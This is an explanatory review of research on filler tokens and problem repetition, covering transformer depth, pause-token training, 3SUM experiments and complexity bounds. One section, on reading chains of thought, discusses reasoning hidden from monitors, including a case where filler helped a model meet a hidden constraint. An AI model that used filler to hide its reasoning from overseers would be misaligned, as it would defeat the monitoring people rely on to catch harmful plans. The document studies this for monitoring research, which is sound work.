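# Filler tokens and problem repetition: how extra text raises language models' accuracy without written reasoning

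## Answering without written reasoning, and two ways to add tokens

Filler tokens are tokens that carry no information about a problem, such as a row of dots or the count "1 2 3", placed between a question and a language model's answer. Problem repetition puts a second copy of the question in the same place. Researchers study both because a model that has to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, sometimes gets more problems right with this extra text. They measure *answer-only accuracy*, the share of problems the model gets right when it must answer at once, with and without the extra text. The difference, in percentage points, is the *uplift*.

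Fifty dots can help a model answer a chemistry question even though they contain no information about chemistry. The most likely explanation is that the model does some computation for every token in the text, including the dots.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token's position and update it through a stack of layers. DeepSeek V3, an open-weights model with 671 billion parameters, has 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward step works on each position separately. Each step adds its result to the position's vector, and this running vector is called the *residual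 stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token and picks one. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Causal masking restricts attention so that each position can read only itself and earlier positions. Developers impose this restriction because they train the model to predict the next token, and a position that could read later ones would copy that token instead of predicting it. In the phrase "tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon", the model's computation at "tungsten" therefore cannot depend on "carbon", six words later.

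Since later text never changes the earlier vectors, the model can store what attention needs from each position and reuse it. For each position and layer, it stores a key, which determines how much a later position draws on this one, and a value, which is the content the later position takes. This store is called the *KV cache*. Apart from the tokens the model writes, it is the only route by which work done at one position reaches another. At layer 30, a position can read only what earlier positions held after 29 layers, so it cannot start layer 1 with what the previous position had computed by layer 61.

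### One question in four versions

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model has to recall the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6) and add them to get 80. Each question has four versions, which differ only in what comes between the question and the answer.

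| Version | Text between question and answer | Longest run of layers leading to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| At once | none | 61 |
| Chain of thought | "Tungsten is 74, carbon is 6, and 74 + 6 is" | up to 61 more for every token written |
| Filler | fifty dots | 61 |
| Repetition | the whole question again | 61 |

In the first version the model has one forward pass. The two recalls can happen in parallel because neither depends on the other, but the addition can't start until both numbers are available. If the model doesn't have both 74 and 6 until layer 50, it has eleven layers left for the sum, and it would have no more for a harder one.

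Work is *parallel* if its parts can be done at the same time, and *serial* if each step needs the result of the one before. Iterated squaring is serial. Starting from 3 and repeatedly squaring and keeping the last two digits gives 9, 81, 61, 21. Barring some shortcut, nobody can produce the fourth number before the third, however many people work on it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) separates the two kinds of work using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit's depth is the time it would need if every gate had its own processor. In a transformer, layers correspond roughly to time and positions to processors, so a forward pass has many processors but little time.

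A *chain of thought*, reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, lets it do more computation in sequence. Once the model has written "74", every later forward pass starts at layer 1 with that number already in the text. If the written reasoning took twelve tokens, the model would run thirteen passes to reach the answer, using up to 793 layers in sequence instead of the 61 available for an immediate answer. Adding 74 and 6 needs far fewer than 793, but for iterated squaring the extra layers determine whether the model can solve the problem. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that a chain of thought dramatically improves accuracy on this and similar tasks, especially for models with few layers.

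Each dot has its own position, and so its own residual stream and its own pass through all 61 layers. Because the dots come after the question, each can attend to all of it. The model may look up the number for tungsten at one dot and the number for carbon at another, and start on the sum at a third once both are available at a lower layer. The answer position can then read the dots' keys and values from the KV cache. Without the dots, it has to gather everything directly from the question in a single vector. Brauer and colleagues found this kind of relay in DeepSeek V3's attention, from the question to the filler and from the filler to the answer, but on these two-fact sums fifty dots raised accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%.

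Adding dots does not lengthen the longest sequence of steps from question to answer, which still runs through 61 layers. At each layer, the fiftieth dot can use what the forty-ninth had computed by the layer below, but nothing later. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a longer input as making the computation wider but never deeper, because depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input. They also prove that on strongly serial tasks, neither filler nor a restated question can replace written reasoning.

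Filler adds very little depth to a model's computation, according to figures from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a model can perform without passing through an interpretable step such as a written token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. A prompt of 100 tokens gives about 11,455. Adding fifty dots raises this to about 11,467, an increase of a tenth of one percent, and only because attention has a longer sum to add up. One written token of reasoning allows a further chain of more than eleven thousand operations.

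Extra token positions give a model extra steps only if its architecture changes. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds to a pretrained model a state that carries over from one token position to the next. After training in which filler replaced part of the reasoning, filler raised the modified model's accuracy by 10 points and lowered the standard model's. Setting the carried state to zero at the filler positions removed the gain. The standard model's drop in accuracy also suggests that the gain came through the carried state, though it doesn't prove that ordinary transformers can't use filler, since DeepSeek V3 is one and does.

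The fourth version, with the question given twice, has the same 61 layers and a similar number of new positions, but unlike dots, the new tokens are about the problem. Causal masking hides the rest of the question from "tungsten" in the first copy, while "tungsten" in the second copy can attend to the complete first copy, including "carbon". This probably matters little for the tungsten question, because the words "atomic number of" come early enough for the recall to start on first reading. It should matter more where the question comes last, as in another of Brauer and colleagues' tasks, which lists definitions such as "ab=51; da=2ab-21" and then asks for 3da-79. When the model first reads the definitions, it has no way to determine which variables it will need and which are distractors. In the second copy, the positions that hold the definitions can also use the question.

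Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, treat a repeated question as a kind of filler because, in their account, any undemanding text before the answer offers the same spare capacity. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, count a sequence as filler only if the same fixed tokens follow every question, which includes dots but excludes a second copy of the question. This stricter definition separates two possible sources of higher accuracy, room to compute and a better reading of the problem.

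### Why filler must follow the question

The fifty dots cannot help the model answer the question if they come before it. Causal masking stops them from attending to later text, so their keys and values are the same whatever the question is. Brauer and colleagues tried this placement and found no improvement on their tasks.

The same reasoning applies to *few-shot examples*, solved problems placed in the prompt to show the format. Brauer and colleagues used five, each with its own row of dots. The model can use those dots to work on the example they belong to, but for the new question they show only that a row of dots comes next, followed by a bare number.

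The position effect is good evidence that filler helps partly because its tokens attend to the question. But extra tokens also shift the positions of the text that follows and change how attention is distributed over the prompt, so Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute uplift to extra computation alone.

### Prefilled and self-generated filler

Filler can be *prefilled* or *self-generated*. The experimenter puts prefilled filler into the context before the model produces anything. The model writes self-generated filler itself, usually after examples that show it doing so.

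For a standard transformer the difference is smaller than it looks. If the tokens are the same, and everything before them is the same, the vectors and the KV cache are the same too, whoever supplied the dots. Writing fifty dots does take fifty successive forward passes, which sounds like the extra time that a chain of thought provides. But when the next token is going to be a dot whatever the earlier layers have computed, no result travels from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next. (A model free to choose *how many* dots to write could pass on a little information through the count, and a fixed number closes that gap.)

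Letting a model write its own filler changes which answers the experimenter can count. Prefilled filler makes the model answer every problem in the prescribed format, but a model that writes its own may depart from it. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce filler itself on 1,300 attempts, and it kept to the format on 927. In 21% of attempts it skipped the filler and answered immediately, in 7% it wrote the wrong number of dots, and in 1% it reasoned in words instead. Scoring only the 927 is reasonable, since the others do not test filler. But if a model tends to break the format on hard problems, the remaining set is easier than the original, and its accuracy is too high for a fair comparison. This *selection effect* gets worse the more often a model slips into visible reasoning.

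### Why this matters for reading the chain of thought

Developers and outside researchers read chains of thought to catch a model reasoning its way towards something harmful, which works only if the reasoning that matters appears in the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the main argument for expecting it to. In a transformer, results from late layers can get back to early ones only through the chain of thought, so a task that needs enough serial work forces the model to put some of that work into words. This argument still holds for serial work when a model uses filler, but it doesn't cover parallel work, which the model can do over dots that look the same whatever it is computing. Pfau and colleagues point out that the most widely used alignment methods judge a model by its output tokens, so these methods can't judge reasoning done over filler. The amount of serial work models can do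 without writing it down seems to be growing slowly. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that this depth closely follows the number of layers across open-weights models and has risen slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that feed internal vectors back into the model in place of written tokens could increase the depth greatly. How much parallel work an ordinary transformer can do without showing it has to be measured. Baherwani and colleagues got Claude Opus 4.5 to meet a hidden arithmetic constraint with the help of filler, but they do not claim that filler would get a model past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

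## 2023: commercial models gain nothing from filler, and one trained model does

The first filler experiments were controls for chain of thought. Written reasoning gives a model both useful text and more computation, and researchers used dots to test how much of the benefit could come from the extra token positions alone. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prompted two Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, to write one dot for every character in the equation that solves the problem. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, the models did about as well as when they answered immediately.

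### Lanham's test for unstated reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used filler to answer a safety question: whether a model's chain of thought is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. It could be unfaithful if the model used the token positions for helpful computation that the words don't mention. In that case, meaningless text of the same length should also raise accuracy.

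The researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant, on eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question, the model wrote 100 chains of thought. They then prompted it for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave each choice. In the filler test, they replaced the chain of thought with copies of a token made of a space and three periods. The number of copies ranged from zero to the number of tokens in that question's longest chain of thought, in steps of five.

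Filler did not raise accuracy on any task. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, accuracy fell slightly as the filler got longer. Lanham and colleagues suggest that long rows of periods may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

The flat result is more informative on some tasks than on others. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain of thought raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and filler reproduced none of that gain, which is good evidence that the gain came from the written steps. On the other seven tasks, the chain of thought changed accuracy by anywhere from −4.7 to +4.4 points, so filler had little gain to reproduce. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, the model already scored 96% without reasoning.

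AQuA is a poorer test of whether the model can use extra positions. Algebra word problems are mostly serial, so filler should help little with them. The prompt also contained no solved examples, so nothing showed the model that a row of periods comes before an answer. Baherwani and colleagues later found that several kinds of filler made a Qwen model worse at multiplication when the prompt had no examples and better when it had ten.

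Lanham and colleagues concluded that models do not use extra computation alone for helpful but unstated reasoning. But they tested filler on only one model, and another of their experiments suggested that model size matters. On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model more often reached its final answer without written reasoning, which gives some reason to doubt that the filler result holds for models of other sizes.

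### Sachan's tests and the exception

Lanham's negative result prompted Kshitij Sachan, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to try filler on other companies' models. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), he had the models write the filler themselves, because this looks more like a chain of thought. Each prompt described the task, told the model to do something easy first, such as counting to ten, and gave three solved examples in that format. He tried counting, the alphabet, repeated ellipses and stock phrases such as "Certainly, I can assist you with that", but dropped the last two after they did poorly in early trials.

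He ran GPT-4 on four kinds of maths problem and GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on some of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing, and they often got the filler itself wrong, for example by skipping a number while counting to 20. GPT-4's results varied by task:

| Task | Effect of filler on GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | about 10 points higher |
| Adding 10 to 15 numbers between −30 and 30 | noisy, perhaps a weak gain |
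| Greatest common divisor of two numbers | noisy, no clear trend |
| Next term of a quadratic sequence | none |

The title includes "mostly" because of the GSM8K gain, which was highly significant on McNemar's test. This test compares the number of problems solved only with filler to the number solved only without it. Sachan saw similar results with a slightly different prompt. Very short filler gave erratic scores, which he thought made sense because reciting two letters of the alphabet is a stranger instruction than reciting all of it. GPT-4 wrote its own filler, so any working it included in a reply would also have raised its score, though the prompt told it to answer without intermediate steps.

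Sachan then tested the GPT-3 family, whose interface reported the probability of each possible answer. This gave a less noisy measure, because the probabilities can shift even when the model's top choice stays the same. He used thirteen tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of varied, often multi-step problems. He hoped to see an effect that grew with model size, but no GPT-3 model gained from filler. He later thought he had probably chosen the wrong tasks, because most of them are serial.

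### Explanations offered at the time

Sachan's own account was that filler adds parallel computation and no serial computation. His example of a task that should benefit is the greatest common divisor. Euclid's algorithm, the usual method, is serial, since each division needs the remainder from the one before. But a model with many spare positions could do it another way:

1. An early layer assigns a different candidate divisor to each filler position.
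2. A middle layer checks at every position, all at the same time, whether the candidate divides both numbers.
3. A late layer collects the results and picks the largest candidate that passed.

For 128 and 352, the position that holds 32 would pass, and no larger candidate would.

This account explains why most of the tasks showed no gain, but it fits GPT-4's results poorly. The greatest common divisor task should have been the easiest to improve, but its results were only noise. The clear gain came on word problems, which Sachan had classed as serial. For addition, he speculated that a model adds unreliably and could use the extra positions to repeat the sum and average out the errors.

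One commenter on the post suggested two other explanations. The first was that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 worse at maths, and that odd text such as a recited alphabet pushed it back towards its earlier behaviour. Sachan replied that GPT-3.5 and Claude had gone through similar training and showed no effect. The second assumed that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token to only some of its sub-networks, so strange input might reach better sub-networks than ordinary maths problems do. Sachan doubted that training would route normal maths problems so badly that filler could recover ten points.

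Another commenter thought that GPT-4 might be big enough to have learned during pretraining to benefit slightly from filler. The objection was that Claude 2 gained nothing despite being nearly as capable as GPT-4, so the benefit would have had to appear within a narrow range of capability. Sachan's data could not distinguish between these explanations, because GPT-4 differed from the other models in size, training and probably architecture.

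### Training a model to pause

If a model doesn't use filler because its training never rewarded doing so, different training should fix this. Goyal, Ji and colleagues at Google Research and Carnegie Mellon University tested this idea in *Think before you speak* (2023). They added a "pause token" to the vocabulary, with its own learnable vector. Unlike a period, which already has a use in ordinary text, the pause token serves only to delay the answer.

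Language models usually go through two stages of training. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and in finetuning it learns a particular task from a smaller set of questions and answers. Goyal and colleagues trained models with pauses in pretraining only, in finetuning only, in both or in neither.

**Pretraining.** Ordinary text has no marked point where an answer begins, so they inserted pauses at random places, at a rate of 10% of the 2,048 positions in each sequence. They then trained the model with the usual loss, except that it was never scored on predicting a pause:

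$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k \notin S} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\tilde{p}_{k+1},\, f(\tilde{p}_{1:k})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the text with pauses inserted, $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the standard penalty for giving the true next token a low probability, and $S$ is the set of positions where the next token is a pause. If a pause falls between "is" and "blue" in "the sky is blue", the loss skips the prediction made at "is" and counts the one made at the pause, where the model has to predict "blue". The model can therefore learn to use the pause to improve that prediction.

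**Finetuning.** They added 10 or 50 pauses after each question and trained the model only on the answer that followed.

**Inference.** When they tested the model, they added the same number of pauses and ignored its output until the last one.

They pretrained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, then finetuned them on nine tasks, with five runs for each. The table below gives the larger model's scores in per cent. Where they tried both 10 and 50 pauses, it shows the better score, as their main results do. This slightly favours the pause models.

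| Task | No pauses in training | Finetuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (answers found in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (fact recall) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long text) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (fact recall) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
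| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Training with pauses in both stages beat standard training on eight of the nine tasks, but the gains were large only on SQuAD, at 19.5 points (the paper's summary gives 18), and CommonsenseQA, at about 8. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about the size of the variation between runs, and it almost disappeared with 50 pauses instead of 10. The model made these gains despite seeing less real text than the standard one, because pauses took up a tenth of its 200 billion pretraining tokens.

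Pretraining with pauses might have made a better model in general, even without pauses at answering time. The models in the third column test this, because they had pauses only in pretraining. Goyal and colleagues saw clear gains there only on CoQA and PhysicalIQA, and concluded that on most tasks the benefit comes from computation over the pauses while answering. Putting the pauses before the question instead of after it gave a SQuAD score of 44.0, above the standard model's 36.4 but well below 55.9. Pauses before the question could still help because, after pretraining, their setup dropped causal masking within the prompt, so earlier tokens could attend to later ones.

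Finetuning alone gave small gains on about five tasks and either had no effect or lowered accuracy on the rest. On GSM8K it lowered accuracy with either number of pauses. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that standard pretraining gives a model a strong bias towards answering quickly, which finetuning can't fully undo. They did not test this directly, but it fits the result of their other control. They gave the standard model 10 or 50 periods at inference and found no gain, as Lanham and colleagues had.

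The smaller model gained on six tasks, but the SQuAD gain disappeared. Goyal and colleagues had thought that small models might benefit most, since they have the least capacity. They now suggest that a small model has too few parameters to do many different computations at once, so it can make little use of the extra positions. They support this with a theorem about tasks made up of many independent computations. If the computations outnumber the input tokens, and the attention module has enough parameters to perform them all, a two-layer transformer can do the task only with pause tokens.

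### How far the null results reached

At the end of 2023, the evidence suggested that commercial models gained nothing from filler on most tasks, and that a model could learn to use filler if its developers included it in pretraining. There was weaker evidence that language models need special training to benefit from filler. Most of the tests used serial tasks, which filler should help least, and the one clear gain without special training came from GPT-4, probably the most capable model anyone had tested. Goyal and colleagues named making delays work on a standard pretrained model as the most pressing next step.

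The conclusion that commercial models gain nothing from filler no longer holds in general. Brauer and colleagues credit this finding to Ryan Greenblatt's tests of December 2025, in which recent Claude and Gemini models gained accuracy from filler without being trained to use it. The 2023 results still stand for the models that Lanham and Sachan tested.

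## 2024 to 2025: what filler can add on algorithmic tasks and in theory

The null results of 2023 left open whether transformers were unable to compute anything useful over dots, had never learned to, or had been tested on the wrong tasks. To find out, Pfau and colleagues built two artificial tasks on which extra positions should help, and trained small models on them from scratch. Unlike Goyal's pause-token models, these were ordinary transformers trained with next-token prediction, and their filler was mostly a row of dots.

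### The 3SUM task

In 3SUM, the model sees a list of inputs and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero. Each input is a short row of digits. Addition works on each digit separately and modulo 10, so 7 + 5 gives 2 and nothing carries over. For inputs $x_0, \dots, x_n$, the answer is True if

$$\exists x_i\, \exists x_j\, \exists x_k : \; x_i + x_j + x_k = \mathbf{0} \bmod 10$$

where $\exists$ means "there is" and $i$, $j$ and $k$ are all different.

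With the four inputs A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the first digits of B, C and D add up to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and the second digits to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Both sums are zero modulo 10, so the answer is True.

Checking every triple takes four sums for four inputs and 220 for twelve, and the number grows with the cube of the list's length. A layer of attention compares positions in pairs, so its work grows only with the square. Pfau and colleagues argue from this, heuristically, that a single pass must run out of capacity on long lists. But no triple depends on the result for any other triple, so the work is parallel and a model can spread it over dots:

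1. In one layer, each dot reads two of the inputs and adds them. Six dots cover the six pairs: AB is 70, AC is 27, AD is 18, BC is 97, BD is 88 and CD is 35.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks through the inputs for one that would bring its sum to zero. The CD dot holds 35 and needs 75, which is B.
3. The answer position reads all the dots and outputs True if any of them found a partner.

The BC and BD dots also have partners, since they belong to the same triple. With twelve inputs, this method needs 66 pair sums instead of 220 triple sums, because the attention in step 2 handles the third input.

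### Results with and without filler

Pfau and colleagues trained a small version of Meta's Llama architecture from scratch on 10 million problems. The model had 34 million parameters, 4 layers and vectors of 384 numbers. Half of the training problems had dots between the list and the answer, and the other half had a written chain of thought that listed the pair sums, such as "AB 70 AC 27 AD 18 BC 97 BD 88 CD B", where the last letter names the input that completes the triple. They then tested the model on 2,000 problems with dots only.

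For comparison, Pfau and colleagues trained models to answer immediately. These models went through the training data 25 times instead of 5, with stronger regularisation because training was unstable with the original settings. For every run, the researchers reported the best score it reached at any point.

With six inputs of three digits each, the model learned the task with or without filler. With more inputs, the models without filler fell behind. At twelve inputs they scored 66%, which Pfau and colleagues call near-random, while the model with filler scored 100%.

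More digits per input had a similar effect. The gap appeared at three digits with ten inputs and at six digits with eight. The number of dots depended only on the number of inputs, so harder problems could show a benefit without more dots. This matters for large models because their many layers might otherwise let them solve any list of practical length without dots.

Pfau and colleagues also tested whether the dots held the computation. They froze a model trained on fourteen inputs with 184 dots and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from some of the dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. Fourteen inputs make 91 pairs, about half of 184, so a model that used one dot for each pair would finish at roughly this point. To check whether the retrained layer was solving the problem by itself, they repeated the test on ten one-digit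 inputs, a task that a model can solve without filler. On that task, 2% of the dots were enough for 100% accuracy.

Pfau and colleagues infer from the gap at twelve inputs that four layers lack the capacity to solve the problem in one pass. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that filler helped, because a four-layer model might be able to solve twelve inputs in one pass even if training did not find the solution. Pfau and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 inputs, but dismiss it as unrealistically loose because it ignores the limits of learning. If the estimate is even roughly right about capacity, filler helped mainly by making a solution easier to learn.

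### A repeated input as filler

The second task, 2SUM-Transform, asks how many pairs in a list add up to zero. An ordinary transformer can do this in one pass, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the list by shifting every digit by a random offset. They chose one of ten sets of offsets for each problem and identified the set only in the last token of the input.

Suppose the true list contains 25 and 85, which add up to zero. If the offsets turn them into 39 and 47, the pair no longer matches, and the model can't undo the change until it has read the last token. Causal masking prevents that token from affecting the vectors at the positions of 39 and 47. A model that doesn't know the offsets could only try all ten sets of them on every pair.

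The filler for this task repeats the input with a dot after each item. This second copy comes after the token that gives the offsets, so the model can restore each item as it rereads it. The chain-of-thought version has the restored value in place of each dot.

| Text between input and answer | Accuracy on 2SUM-Transform |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Repeated input with dots | 93.6% |
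| None | 78.7% |
| (Always giving the most common answer) | 63% |

Filler produced about nine tenths of the accuracy gain that the chain of thought did. These figures come from the best of five runs for each condition, because results varied a lot between runs. The models without filler reached 75% after their first pass through the data and improved little after that. Pfau and colleagues conclude that these models learned hardly anything beyond the statistics of the answers.

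This design is meant to mimic a common situation in which a question follows a long document and a language model might repeat the question before answering. The experiment is a trained, artificial case of problem repetition. Because the copied items and the dots always appeared together, it can't show how much each contributed.

### Which training data taught the model to use dots

Every success so far came from training that mixed filler with a particular kind of chain of thought. The chains for 3SUM list the same pair sums in the same order for every problem, and no sum depends on another. Pfau and colleagues call such chains *parallelizable*. Most written reasoning is *instance-adaptive*, meaning that each step depends on the result of the previous one.

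They also wrote instance-adaptive chains for 3SUM. For the inputs A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the chain looks for triples whose first digits add up to zero modulo 10, and only then checks the second digits. A, B and C pass on the first digit (1 + 7 + 2 = 10) but fail on the second (5 + 5 + 2 = 12, which leaves 2). The chain then tries B, C and D, which pass on both. This saves work, as it would for a person solving the problem by hand. But the second check needs the result of the first, so the model can't run the procedure across dots that all compute in parallel.

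| Training data for 3SUM | Accuracy when tested with filler |
|---|---|
| Filler and parallelizable chains | 100% with twelve inputs |
| Filler and instance-adaptive chains | at or below the no-filler level in eight of nine runs |
| Filler only | about 71% with fourteen inputs, no better than without filler |

The ninth run with instance-adaptive chains, which used ten inputs, scored above 95%. It still scored 93.0% with a tenth of its dots, so it was probably solving most problems without the dots.

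Training on dots alone fails because the model's target at each dot is just the next dot, which it can predict without doing any arithmetic. The only useful signal comes from the answer at the end of the row, and that doesn't specify what to compute at each dot. The parallelizable chains supply a target for every pair sum. The model presumably learns to compute these sums in order to write them, then uses the same computation on dots.

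From these results, Pfau and colleagues inferred that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, because ordinary text mostly shows serial, instance-adaptive reasoning. They expected the ability to emerge if natural language contained enough problems with parallel solutions and ordinary text provided enough supervision for them. They also warned against extrapolating from the failures of existing models to larger ones. The warning proved justified, since Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 gain from filler without any training aimed at it.

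### AC0, TC0 and the limit on filler

How much filler could add for any transformer, however well trained, is a question for complexity theory. The theory compares a transformer to a *Boolean circuit*, a network of simple gates that takes in bits and puts out a bit. The circuit's depth is the longest path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. Two classes of problem matter here:

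- **AC0** contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates. A fixed depth means that the circuit for a million bits has no more layers than the one for ten. A polynomial number means at most $n^c$ gates for inputs of $n$ bits, with $c$ the same for every length. A gate may take any number of inputs, so a single OR gate can determine whether a long string contains a 1.
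- **TC0** has the same limits on depth and size but adds threshold gates, which test whether more than a certain number of their inputs are 1. In effect, these circuits can count.

Parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, separates the two classes. AC0 circuits cannot compute it for all lengths, but threshold circuits can, using two layers. The first layer has one gate for each number $j$ from 1 to the string's length $n$, and the gate outputs $t_j = 1$ if the string contains at least $j$ ones and 0 otherwise. The second layer computes $t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - t_4$ and so on, which equals 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For the string 1011, the first three gates output 1 and the fourth outputs 0, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1.

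A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each attention step takes a weighted average over all positions, and a threshold circuit can compute that average in a few layers. Theorists have used these two facts to prove that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0.

Pfau and colleagues extend the result to filler. Suppose a threshold circuit of fixed depth and size $\mathrm{poly}(n)$ can simulate a transformer on $n$ tokens. If we add a polynomial number of dots, the input length is still polynomial in $n$. The circuit for the longer input has the same depth, and its size is also polynomial in $n$, because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. The transformer with filler is therefore still in TC0.

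The argument doesn't apply to a chain of thought, because every written token makes the matching circuit deeper. With enough written steps, a transformer can solve problems such as composing a long list of permutations or determining whether a path connects two points in a graph. Most complexity theorists expect these problems to lie outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

Besides writing out steps or adding filler, a model can get more computation by running the same block of layers several times, which is called *looping*. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that looping adds depth and filler adds width. A model with both can solve graph connectivity if the number of loops grows slowly with the length of the input, while filler alone keeps it within TC0.

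### What filler adds inside TC0

Pfau and colleagues suggest that the benefit of filler depends on a problem's *quantifier depth*, the number of nested "there is" or "for all" statements needed to express it. 3SUM has a depth of three. They expect a transformer without filler to struggle beyond a depth of two, because attention relates positions in pairs. With $n^k$ filler tokens, a model could handle a depth of $k$ by using each token to check one combination of values. In 2024 they left open whether this covers everything in TC0.

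Merrill and Sabharwal answered this question a year later by proving that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Their proof makes the quantifier account concrete by writing each TC0 problem as a logical formula whose variables range over positions in the input. For a formula with $k$ variables and an input of length $n$, the model gets $n^k$ filler tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Each layer then evaluates one more part of the formula at every token.

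For 3SUM with the inputs 05, 75, 22 and 13, there are 64 tokens, one for each choice of $(i, j, k)$ from A, B, C and D.

1. The token for (B, C, D) checks whether those three inputs are distinct and add up to zero, and stores "true". The token for (B, C, A) stores "false".
2. To settle "there is a $k$", each token averages the results of the tokens that agree with it on $i$ and $j$. The four tokens that start with (B, C) contain one "true", so the average is 1/4.
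3. The model compares this average with $1/(2n)$, here 1/8. One "true" among four is enough to exceed it, and none is not.
4. Two more layers do the same for $j$ and $i$.

The threshold is just below 1 for a "for all" statement and one half for "most". The method works for every problem in the class, but it uses more filler than necessary, since the pair-sum algorithm needs only six dots for the same problem. The proof also uses filler to get around causal masking. It gives each layer a fresh row of $n$ filler tokens, so tokens in each row can attend to the entire previous row and the model can behave as if it had no mask.

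### London and Kanade's theorems

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, study how the effect of pause tokens depends on the precision of the model's numbers. They consider numbers with a fixed number of bits, regardless of input length, and numbers whose bits grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which is about 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. Logarithmic precision is enough to count the tokens, but a model with fixed precision can no longer count them once the input is long enough.

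| Precision of the model's numbers | Without filler | With polynomially many filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | only part of AC0 | all of AC0 |
| Logarithmic | inside TC0, possibly all of it | all of TC0 |

The proof that filler gives the full class shows how to build a transformer that runs any given circuit. Each gate and each wire between gates has its own filler token. The position vectors, which tell a transformer where each token is, contain the wiring plan. Two transformer layers compute one circuit layer. In the first, every wire token copies the value of the gate or input bit where the wire starts. In the second, every gate token averages the values of its incoming wires and turns the result into 0 or 1.

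An OR gate outputs 1 if the average is above zero. For an AND gate, the wires carry flipped values, so a 0 arrives as a 1, and the gate outputs 1 only if the average is zero. Fixed precision is enough for both gates because they only test whether the average is zero. A threshold gate depends on how many wires are on, which is why TC0 requires more bits as the input grows.

They also prove that filler lets fixed-precision transformers solve more problems. Without filler, a transformer has $n$ positions, and a circuit of size about $n^k$ can simulate it for some fixed $k$. But for every $k$, AC0 contains problems that need more than $n^k$ gates, so the model cannot solve every problem in the class. Filler removes this limit because the model can have as many positions as the circuit has gates.

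This version of the separation allows a different, freely designed model for every input length. Under the more realistic condition that one simple procedure generates all the models, London and Kanade get a weaker result, for transformers with a fixed number of layers and a number of filler tokens that grows faster than any polynomial. They also prove that depth still matters with filler, because for any fixed number of layers, some larger fixed number lets a model with polynomially many filler tokens solve more problems.

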